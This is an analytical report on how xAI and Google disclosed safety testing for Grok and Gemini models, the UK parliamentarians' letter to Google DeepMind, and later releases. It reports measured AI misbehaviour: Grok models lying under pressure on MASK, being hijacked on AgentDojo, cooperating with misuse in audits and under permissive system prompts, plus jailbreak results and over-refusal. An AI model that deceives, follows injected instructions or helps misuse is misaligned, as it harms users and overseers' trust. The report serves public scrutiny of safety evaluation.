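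These figures are the closest xAI came to publicly checking a model against its August 2025 limit on malicious use, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. A filter that misses 3% of those questions keeps Grok 4.1 within the limit, but one that misses 20% does so only if the model itself refuses most of what gets through. Stein-Perlman had complained in August that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, and the answer could have decided whether Grok 4.1 passed. In the card, xAI did not compare the figures with the limit or say whether its test questions were the ones it had built with SecureBio.

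The results are mixed, but Grok 4.1 is the first Grok model to reach the fifth grade, a working safeguard supported by some published evidence.

It is less clear whether the filter lasted. For Grok 4.20, xAI repeated word for word its sentence from the Grok 4.1 card that the filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but left out the table of figures that the sentence had summarised. In its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI wrote that the model "may be augmented" with filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For Grok 4.6, it wrote that it had added these filters "on some deployment surfaces".

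People could reach Grok 4.5 and 4.6 through many products, or "surfaces": xAI's own programming interface, its coding agent Grok Build, Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and services such as OpenRouter and Cloudflare that pass requests on to many companies' models. xAI doesn't say which of these have the filters. Elsewhere in both cards, it describes dedicated filters for biological and chemical weapons as part of its defences, so it had not abandoned them.

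The new wording may reflect only legal caution and the fact that, when xAI wrote the two cards, neither model was in its consumer apps, where most of the public would use Grok. But the wording affects how much the test results are worth. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests "with the full suite of safeguards enabled", but it published no score for products without the filters. On this evidence, the protection of Grok 4.1 survived in some form, but no outsider could confirm that later models had it everywhere, so xAI falls short of the sixth grade.

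### Refusals, jailbreaks and agents

The next table compares the percentage scores xAI published for six models, using the version of each model that reasons before it answers. A low score is better in every row except virology, where a high score means the model knows more that could be misused.

| What the score counts | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
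| Harmful requests answered | 0 (English only) | 0 (English only) | 7 | 0 | 1.1 (new test) | 0.93 (new test) |
| AgentHarm: harmful multi-step tasks accepted | 14 | 8 | 14 | 30 | Not reported | Not reported |
| AgentDojo: successful hijackings | 2 | 0 | 5 | 33 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test: correct answers | 60 (text only) | 54.5 (text only) | 61 (text only) | 54 | 65.5 (with images) | 67.4 (with images) |
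| MASK: lies under pressure | 43 | 47 | 49 | 27 (modified) | 0.67 (role-play excluded) | 1.9 (role-play excluded) |

The excellent refusal scores in xAI's 2025 model cards before Grok 4.1 covered only harmful requests in English, although xAI had claimed to test Grok 4 in several languages. xAI discovered the cause, an error in its settings, while preparing the Grok 4.1 card. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. xAI deserves some credit for reporting the error, because the test is private and nobody outside the company could have found it.

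According to that card, Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests when xAI added a jailbreak (2% at most) than without one, although an effective jailbreak should have the opposite effect. Perhaps the model recognised xAI's stock jailbreaks as attacks and refused more often. If so, the low score is weak evidence of how it would respond to a new jailbreak.

In April 2026, five months after writing that Grok 4.1 refused almost all harmful requests, xAI published a comparison that was much less flattering to the model. It had built an auditing tool on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic had released for others to use. An AI auditor develops a short human-written scenario into a detailed situation and pressures the model to misbehave. xAI found that Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of the chat scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. The percentages depend on how hard the scenarios are, so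 they can't be compared with the refusal scores, but the order of the models is still informative because all of them met the same kind of scenario. By xAI's own measure, Grok 4.1, the first full successor to the model that Barak and Marks had criticised, was easier to misuse than that model.

Grok 4.20's safety results recovered in conversation but worsened when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It accepted 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice Grok 4's share. On AgentDojo, the hijacking test, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, against 2% for Grok 4. In the audit, xAI also gave the model system prompts that encouraged misuse, and cooperation rose to 32%, double the figure for Grok 4. xAI explains this last result as a side effect of training Grok 4.20 to follow system prompts more faithfully. Business customers write their own system prompts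 and want a model that follows them, but such a model leaves more to the customer's good faith. xAI did not explain the AgentDojo figure.

xAI then dropped both agent tests from its cards, just as it began to sell Grok mainly as an agent for coding and office work. It did report some replacements. In HackerBench, its own set of hacking tasks, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the harmful requests, against 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, and it refused none of the harmless ones. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9%. These are good scores, on a test that xAI wrote and that only xAI can run. The company has also published one comparison that was plainly unfair to a rival. In the Grok 4.5 card it reported that Grok, with its safeguards removed, could exploit 80.4% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, and that Opus 4.8 could exploit 0.0%, because Opus had refused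 to try. A footnote explained the zero. For the next card SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores without safeguards from their own safety reports where it could, and Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%.

xAI tested its 2026 models against a changing collection of jailbreaks, some of them spread over several messages. It reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused, and Grok 4.6 with 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Grok 4.6 also gave in to 1.0% of longer attacks, in which the user works gradually towards the forbidden answer. All these rates are low, but the company improved on its own collection and did worse on the one that outsiders can use to check its results. None of the rates measures how well Grok resists a skilled person who keeps working on a single dangerous question until it answers, which was the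 test that Stein-Perlman had said was missing from the Grok 4 card.

There is better evidence that xAI widened what it wants Grok to refuse. In 2025 its policy was to refuse only when the user clearly intended harm. For its 2026 models, xAI reports results on BioUseBench, a test whose most severe questions have no malicious purpose but whose answers could still help someone with dangerous biology. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of those questions and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%.

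Some of the progress came from research published by the critics' own laboratories. xAI trained Grok 4.20 on examples in which the model reasons through the refusal policy before it answers, and it credits a 2024 paper that Barak co-wrote on "deliberative alignment", a method developed by OpenAI. The company also drew on a later OpenAI paper about safer answers to borderline questions and on the auditing tool from Anthropic, where Marks works. This doesn't show that xAI was responding to those researchers' complaints, since the methods were free and useful to anybody who wanted a model to refuse more reliably.

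### How "highest concern" became "sub-threshold"

In August 2025, xAI called biology Grok 4's area of highest concern. In July 2026, SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". Grok 4.5 had scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the human experts' score.

The change in the test doesn't explain xAI's milder verdict on Grok 4.5. xAI used only the questions without images for its three 2025 models, and the version with images for Grok 4.5. The Grok 4.20 card gives Grok 4's score as 55% instead of the earlier 60%. xAI doesn't explain the revision, but it would fit a switch to the full set of questions. If that is the reason, Grok 4.5 scored about ten points higher than Grok 4 on the same test, even though xAI was less worried about Grok 4.5.

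The threshold is harder to examine because xAI does not print it in either card. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI names its December 2025 framework as the source of its capability thresholds. The August 2025 framework had no such threshold, only a limit on restricted questions answered, and a model can know a great deal and still answer none of them. xAI thus went from comparing a model's knowledge with that of human experts to comparing it with a number xAI set itself, and readers of the card cannot tell how close the model came to that number. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, and SpaceXAI again placed it below the thresholds.

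xAI explains "sub-threshold" by adding that the score indicates "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". That may be right, because a trained virologist needs less help from a chatbot. But according to the paragraph xAI deleted from the Grok 4 card, UK AISI had worried about the help an unprotected model could give a non-expert, and Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4 dealt with the same danger. xAI still published no trial with human participants for any of these models, so its cards contain no measurement of how much Grok helps a beginner.

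xAI also contradicted itself about whether it removed the safeguards for some of these tests. The Grok 4.5 card says the WMDP scores came from a model with its safeguards in place. The Grok 4.6 card reprints the same Grok 4.5 scores (90.9% in biology and 87.3% in chemistry) in a section where the safeguards were off unless otherwise stated. Refusals can't have lowered scores this high by much, but the contradiction also makes it unclear whether the safeguards were on for Grok 4.5's virology test.

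Grok 4.5's card also differs from the earlier ones in its purpose. xAI opened the Grok 4.20 card by saying it would assess the model's safety profile. In the Grok 4.5 card, it writes instead that "the primary purpose of this model card is to detail the capabilities" of the model, so that readers know where it is most useful. The first ten or so pages of results cover coding, office work, AI research and search, and the safety results come after them. In another version of the card, xAI added a section on engineering tests. xAI also advertises its safeguards as "non-intrusive" and promises never to hand a request silently to a weaker model. The card is still a safety report, since it contains safety results, but it is also sales material for buyers who mostly dislike refusals. Misuse safeguards can therefore lose xAI sales, which seems to have shaped how it describes them.

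### The honesty limit

xAI's other limit, on loss of control, faded as well. The August 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. Grok 4 Fast, released a month later, met the limit when it reasoned first (47%) and exceeded it when it didn't (63%). This was the second breach in a month, after Grok Code Fast 1. xAI reported the figure without mentioning the limit.

xAI had found that a few sentences telling Grok to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% and 54%. In one place in the card, it claims to have built such an instruction into Grok 4 Fast, but in another it writes that the system prompt in use contained no explicit instruction against deception. It advises developers who care about truthfulness to add one themselves. Grok 4.1 then scored just under the limit, at 49% with reasoning and 46% without.

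By 2026 the 50% limit no longer seemed to constrain xAI's releases. For Grok 4.5, xAI used a corrected version of MASK that does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and the rate fell to 0.67%. The correction is defensible, since Stein-Perlman had objected that a model playing such a role is only being obedient. But the new figure can't be compared with the old limit, and SpaceXAI says it treats the result as an indicator for the release, "rather than a pass/fail result", so a model can no longer fail the test. Stein-Perlman would probably not regret the loss of the limit, but he had also asked for a better replacement.

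### What outsiders tested

In 2026, xAI's model cards again mentioned outside testers, mostly without naming them. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 to "third-party evaluators", who tried to get past its refusals with a focus on catastrophic risks. It also gave an early version to outside evaluators to audit for deception and scheming. It reported no findings from either test. Even good results would have left some doubt, because early versions differ from the final product.

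For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators a version with no restrictions, and it reports that they corroborated its own findings on hacking. It doesn't name them. The model card ends by thanking fourteen partners by name, most of which had measured the model's abilities in areas such as legal work or mechanical design. One of them, the data company Scale AI, had also run a safety test, in which Grok 4.6 correctly handled 97.9% of requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Commitment VIII of the Seoul text is to explain the part outsiders play. By that standard, xAI did better than in 2025, when it said nothing about outside testers for Grok 4 Fast or Grok 4.1. It did less well than in the deleted paragraph about UK AISI, which had named the tester and summarised its conclusions.

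The most informative outside test of Grok's safeguards came from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological research. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), LatchBio published an independent analysis on 1 September 2026 that included a set of tasks called BioSecBench-Refusal. Some of the tasks are routine biology adapted from published papers. The other 46 look routine but hide a hazard, for instance in the attached data or a mislabelled file. To do well, a model has to inspect the material, because one that only reacts to words like "toxin" will block the harmless tasks and let the dangerous ones through.

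According to xAI's summary of LatchBio's results, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model in the test to score above 50% on both, which xAI presents as a victory over its rivals. If LatchBio's comparison is sound, this is a marked change for a company whose model had answered a plain request about sarin a year before. However, xAI had reason to publicise a test that it won.

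The same result also shows how much xAI's internal tests leave out. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of xAI's own dangerous biology and chemistry requests but failed to refuse about 41% of LatchBio's. xAI's requests ask openly for something dangerous, whereas LatchBio's hide the danger, as a competent attacker would. The 41% overstates the help an attacker would have got, because not refusing a task isn't the same as completing it. Still, the large gap between the two results fits Stein-Perlman's suspicion that xAI had scored well on the Grok 4 refusal test by asking obviously dangerous questions.

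xAI says that it stops some misuse after the event, by monitoring sessions and users for patterns of attack, and it promises more tests by outsiders. It also explains in the same post how it weighs the two kinds of error. When a model refuses harmless biological work, it can slow down doctors and the people who watch for epidemics, and SpaceXAI considers that risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

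## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the UK parliamentarians' letter to Google

On 25 March 2025, three and a half months before xAI released Grok 4, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without a safety report. Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". By early April, TIME reported, Google had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The AI newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Google's announcement never used the word "safety".

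On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said that Google releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes a model card when it launches the finished product, and that it had already run safety tests on the model. This explanation doesn't suit a model that Google was offering to all its free users, though it would be fair for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Google also didn't treat the experimental version as a rough draft, since its model card for the next version, called "Preview", used the performance scores from the experimental model of 25 March.

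In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) of Fortune reported on 9 April that Google had not answered when they asked whether British or American government testers had evaluated the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British testers, so its silence was noticeable. On 2 April a spokesperson had told them that Google ran "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a fuller report and model cards were "forthcoming".

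### What Google published between April and June

Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, and only about two of the pages concern safety. TIME reported eight pages, evidently counting the cover, while Fortune reported six, probably leaving out the cover and the last page, which holds only a short list.

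Google reported on those pages that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its content policies less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier model, by 3.6 percentage points for text requests and 4.2 points for requests with images. Google left out the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement was large. It listed the main safety limitations as refusing too often and a tone that could still seem "preachy". It said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. It promised separate reports on them at regular intervals, "including one coming soon", and a full technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available.

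*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, as calling the card's documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, and perhaps still had not finished them. He thought Google might instead have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

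On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results from specific evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Readers now had the most important information about the risk of misuse. Bankston's mid-April complaint probably didn't prompt the new version, because Google had already promised in the first card to report on dangerous capabilities. The earlier criticism may have led Google to publish sooner, since Doshi had suggested that the card would wait for the finished product and Google published it while the model was still a preview. The longer technical report followed in June, about three months after the public first got the model.

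By the time the letter appeared on 29 August, all three documents had therefore been public for about two months or longer.

### How the letter came about, and what it asked for

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* it had forecast that more than 100 people would attend, and in *The Google DeepMind Protest* it calls the event its biggest protest yet. The organisers conceded that current models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but worried that a company that ignores its pledges while the risks are low may also ignore them when the risks are high.

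PauseAI volunteers then emailed their MPs to ask them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) is dated 29 August and makes the same three demands, word for word, as the protest:

1. Google DeepMind should define "deployment" in the ordinary sense, so that a model the public can use counts as deployed.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models.
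3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent bodies involved in testing, with the exact dates of their work.

The press reported 60 signatories, but the published list now has 63 names, so three people probably signed late. Only 14 signatories were MPs. Another 22, including two bishops, sat in the House of Lords, and the other 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which could not pass an AI law for the whole country. The signatories came from more than ten parties, but only three of the MPs belonged to Labour, the governing party. The best-known signatories included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for digital rights.

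None of the demands would have changed how Gemini responds to requests for help with a weapon. Browne warned of a race to deploy powerful AI "without proper safeguards", but the letter he signed asked for definitions, a timetable and names. If Google had agreed to everything, the result would have been better documents, the third grade on the scale used here. The third demand could still improve safety indirectly, because a company that must publish testing dates has a reason to bring testers in before a release.

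The bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, complained about the testing itself. He told TIME to imagine a carmaker that released a vehicle and asked the public for feedback "when the brakes don't work". He also asked how much of Google's investment went into public safety and how much into computing power. The letter's three demands did not include a request for those figures.

### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

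In the background paper that accompanies the letter, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I, on assessing a model's risks before deploying it, and of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII, on explaining the role outsiders play.

The first charge rests partly on the late publication of the first model card. That is weak evidence, because commitment I is about testing, and a company can test a model before release and publish the results later. Google said in April that it had tested the model before release, and wrote in the card that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed the results and made the release decisions. Outsiders could not check these claims, but no evidence contradicts them.

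PauseAI also objected that Google had not mentioned outside testers in the first model card. The objection grew stronger on the day of the letter, when Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. Testing that starts after a release can help with later versions, but it can't inform the decision to release. However, the pledge to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" leaves the choice of testers and timing largely to the company. Google also worked with three private organisations but has not said when they got the model. If any of them had it before 25 March, Google could claim to have met even this part of the commitment.

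Whether Google broke the pledge depends largely on what counts as deploying a model. If the experimental release was only a trial, Google could argue that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its true deployment. The signatories rejected this argument in advance, writing that when anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They are right as far as misuse is concerned, because someone looking for dangerous help can use the model whether or not Google calls it experimental. The charge under commitment I is therefore fair as a complaint about the spirit of the pledge, which is all that PauseAI claimed, but a breach of the pledge's wording remains unproved.

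The case under commitment VIII is stronger, because Google could have met it even by admitting that no government had tested the model. Fortune asked Google about this directly, and Google did not answer. According to PauseAI, Google did not say in the June report whether any of the outside testers worked for a government, and it left them unnamed, as it had in the 28 April model card.

Google could point out that commitment VIII has no deadline and doesn't mention individual releases. It would have more difficulty arguing that the information was too sensitive, because a tester's identity reveals little about how to misuse a model, and Google emailed the testers' names to a magazine journalist in August, 157 days after the release. Whether this was a breach or very late compliance, Google had not done what it had promised when the question mattered most.

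The White House commitments, which covered new models more powerful than those of July 2023, might have given the critics a firmer basis. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered, and Google's own boasts about the model make that hard to deny. Google's plan to publish a full technical report only "once per model family" also looks narrower than a promise about every significant release. But the White House text has no deadline either, and British legislators had an obvious reason to cite a pledge their own government had negotiated.

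Zach Stein-Perlman, who was criticising xAI's safety framework at about the same time, at first took Google's side in an online discussion of the letter. He argued that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly, but had not promised to do so at release. He also thought public release was a poor time to share this information, partly because he thinks most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally before releasing them. He thought that whether Google had broken its promise to assess risks before release depended on what "assess" meant and on facts he did not remember.

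Others answered each of his points. One participant wrote that a promise to inform the public naturally means informing people while the information is still useful, and that a company that intends something else should say so when it signs. Another considered the date of the report a side issue. This participant took the delay as a sign that Google hadn't tested the model thoroughly beforehand, and thought the news about UK AISI was worse than anything in the letter. The same participant guessed that if the institute had no access before the release, no other outsider did either. That guess is plausible, but Google's answer doesn't show whether it is right.

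Stein-Perlman apologised for commenting without reading everything and agreed that "on balance" Google had not fully complied. He added that perhaps he didn't care much about these particular commitments. His change of mind carries some weight because he follows such pledges closely and was sceptical at first, but he was not persuaded that the breach made Gemini dangerous.

Disagreement remained about timing. One participant preferred a deadline one month after release, fearing that companies would rush their evaluations if they had to publish on the day. By that standard, the first card was on time and the 17-page version was about four days late. The letter would allow such a rule, since it asks Google to publish a timeline and doesn't insist on same-day reports.

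Stein-Perlman also objected that Meta and xAI were far worse, and that Google was at worst third-best at publishing its results. The facts support him. When the letter came out, Google had published evaluations of dangerous capabilities for its leading model, while xAI had only just issued its first safety report. Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. Singling out Google may therefore have been less fair, but the charge against it was no less true. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about the other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Participants in the online discussion added that Google had a reputation to lose, whereas few people would have been surprised by another complaint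 about xAI.

One drawback of choosing targets this way is that a company that publishes a thin report gives its critics something to quote, while one that publishes nothing may get less attention from legislators in a country where it has no office. Browne would answer that Google matters more as an example, because smaller companies are unlikely to keep their promises if a leading one treats its own as optional.

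### What Google disclosed in reply

In response, Google spokespeople told both TIME and Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Hassabis does not appear to have replied publicly.

In further answers, Google gave TIME new information: it had shared the model with UK AISI and with "a diverse group of external experts" that included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The table compares this with what Google had disclosed before.

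| Google's disclosure | Date in 2025 | Days after release | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model card | 16 April | 22 | Not mentioned |
| Expanded model card | 28 April | 34 | Mentioned, not named |
| Technical report | June | About three months | Not named, according to PauseAI |
| Answers to TIME | 29 August | 157 | UK AISI, after the release; Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, no dates given |

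The letter's signatories took their case from Fortune, TechCrunch and Google's documents. The missing report, the "experimental" explanation, and Google's silence about governments and the results of its own tests were already public. The only new information the signatories obtained was the answer to a question that Google had ignored in April, and it helped them more than it helped Google. Google's prepared statement placed UK AISI's checks within its "development process", which most readers would take to mean before the launch, but the further answer corrected that impression.

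The letter probably prompted the disclosure, since TIME had it in advance and asked Google the question again. But the question may also have been easier for Google to answer by August. If UK AISI had not yet received the model on 9 April, a truthful answer then would have been that no British tester had seen it, and Google may have preferred to wait until it had something better to report. Neither TIME nor Fortune reported an answer about American government testers, although Fortune had also asked about them.

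Google met the letter's demands only in part. It named testers in the press, but only for this model, and gave a rough order of events instead of exact dates. It did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports. It also announced no new test or safeguard, so on the scale of responses its reply counts as a statement, although a more informative one than most.

### Questions in Parliament

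Before the letter, an MP had tried to get the government to take a position. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records, lists a written question of 24 June asking whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments. A more pointed question on 2 July, which Parallel Parliament (2025) lists under the same title, asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

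Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave the same answer to both questions, saying that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was talking to the major developers, including Google DeepMind, about their safety frameworks. She also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published. She repeated the first two points in reply to a companion question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about how the government would hold all the signatories to their pledges.

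Clark did not assess Google's conduct or say whether UK AISI had tested the model, although the institute is part of her department. According to TIME, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had gone further while campaigning in 2024, saying he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests.

On 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who had signed the letter, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs hold debates without voting on the subject. Miller and another member of PauseAI had helped him prepare. According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025), Mohamed argued that UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill and called for an AI bill. In his opening speech he mentioned Google DeepMind only to praise AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed, made the sharpest remark about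 the pledges. She said she did not "completely agree with the Government that AI companies are conforming with international agreements", and asked for compulsory evaluations of the most advanced models before release.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, told MPs that UK AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had strengthened companies' safeguards. He would not commit to a bill and did not take up Dodds's point about the agreements. In January 2026 he refused to say which companies had given the institute early access to their newest models. He wrote, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The letter's third demand therefore depends almost entirely on the companies, because the government won't routinely name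 UK AISI as a tester if Google chooses not to.

By then, ministers had drawn closer to Google. A written answer of 29 December, on Parallel Parliament, describes a non-binding memorandum under which Google DeepMind gives British scientists priority access to its AI tools and deepens its research with UK AISI. The partnership could help the institute get models early, but it also gives the government a reason to avoid a public dispute with Google over models that arrived late.

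Two signatories, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne and Baroness Kennedy, had the chance to question Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, at a hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026. (The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, is misdated 2025.) Swayne asked whether users should be able to know that a service relies on AI. Walden replied that Google had "traditionally been a leader on transparency" and cited its model cards as an example.

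Hassabis has since asked for more government involvement than the letter did. In July 2026, he proposed a new American body with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

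## Google's later Gemini releases, measured against the letter's three demands

Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, entered public preview on 18 November 2025, 81 days after the letter, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Public Preview* (2025), a review by Harvey, a legal-software company that had tried the model early.

Google had a safety report ready when it launched Gemini 3. Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, referred readers to a model card, and Google published a separate 25-page report on the model's dangerous capabilities the same month. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had waited 22 days for the first card. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave Google credit for publishing its safety results with the model.

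The table gives the report delay for each main release after the letter. Gemini 4 Argon appears twice because Google released it in two stages.

| Release | Available | Safety report | Report delay | What is known about outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Preview, 18 November 2025 | Model card and 25-page report, November 2025 | 0 days for the card | Four named at launch, including UK AISI; no dates |
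| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Model card, December 2025 | Same month | Unclear |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | No separate report confirmed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview, week of 16 February 2026 | Model card, February 2026 | 12 days at most | Unclear |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | By October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, limited release | 30 September 2026 | 14-page card and 217-page report, October 2026 | Probably 13 days | US government process |
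| Gemini 4 Argon, general release | 13 October 2026 | Same documents | None apparent | UK AISI testing by 12 October |

Some delays are uncertain because Google gives only a month on its newer documents, including the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Argon's general release came with a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and the full report probably appeared the same day.

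Even on the least favourable reading, Google has not repeated the 22-day gap for any release whose dates are known.

### Whether a preview counts as deployment

The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google did not adopt that definition in its reply, but in November 2025 it acted on something close to it. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states that the company runs its main dangerous-capability evaluations for "the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, and declares Gemini 3 Pro "acceptable for deployment". Google was offering Gemini 3 Pro only as a preview, so the preview must have been the deployment. In April 2025, Google had excused the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental.

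When Google launched Gemini 3, it also held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. It gave the mode to safety testers first and said in the launch post that it was "taking extra time for safety evaluations" before offering it to subscribers.

According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google gave Argon on 30 September to vetted cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Programme and planned to add paying customers later. The public could not use the model, so by the letter's definition it was not yet deployed and Google did not need to have published a report. The delay before the report still matters a little, because some of those defenders received Argon without its safeguards against hacking. For about two weeks, people outside Google had the most dangerous version of the model while nobody outside could read the company's account of its risks. Google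 could answer that it had chosen these users carefully, which it could not have said of the hundreds of millions of people who got Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A timetable for testing, but not for publishing

The letter's request for a timetable has had the least effect. Google's safety framework requires the company to test a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and to test later versions again if they show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That rule gives no date for publishing the results, and none of Google's announcements of these releases promised one for future models.

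Google also did not settle on how much to publish with each release. It published a full report for Gemini 3 Pro and a summary in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page, which collects the full reports, still listed only Gemini 3 Pro.

Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the tests its framework requires but published only a short summary, to the effect that there was nothing to see. The model had reached no alert threshold that Gemini 3 Pro had not already reached. Google reported gains in AI research and on its tests for misalignment, again without details, and judged the model too inconsistent to cross a threshold. Outsiders need those details to check that judgment, though Google could argue that a successor that crosses no new threshold doesn't need a second long report. Google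 does not appear to have answered him.

The Deep Think upgrade is a harder case because its users had the improved reasoning about a week before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose card covered it. Google released the upgrade on 12 February (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*) and then used it as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Swagath (2026) in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*.

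So far, Google has published a full report for a new generation and a summary for the versions in between. This resembles the plan it described in 2025, which was one technical report per model family. Google did not fully release a Pro model between February and October 2026 that would have tested the pattern further, because it dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, as CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports.

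### Who tested the models, and when

Of the letter's three demands, Google came closest to meeting the one on outside testers. At the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". Google had given TIME the same four names in August, but this time it published them on launch day, and UK AISI had tested the model before its release instead of after.

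Google named some of the outside testers in its launch post, but it left out the dates, which the letter had asked for. The safety report itself refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", which does not show even how many there were. Readers therefore cannot match the names to the findings or tell, for instance, whether UK AISI or a private firm ran the tests on biological weapons. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not understand why Google would not name the institutions, though the launch post had named some, and that he hoped they were reputable.

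According to the report, the outside testers examined "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, so they must have had access before Google finished the model. Google ran its own automated evaluations on the final version, found no material change and relied on the earlier results. This is a normal compromise, since outside testing takes time and developers keep changing a model until late in development, but it leaves a small risk that the released model differs in a way that matters.

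Three weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a new memorandum of understanding. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a move from testing towards joint research on how to monitor a model's reasoning, how chatbots affect people emotionally, and how AI may change the labour market. Google also agreed to share proprietary models and data. It did not promise in the announcement to give the institute every new model before release or to publish the dates of any test.

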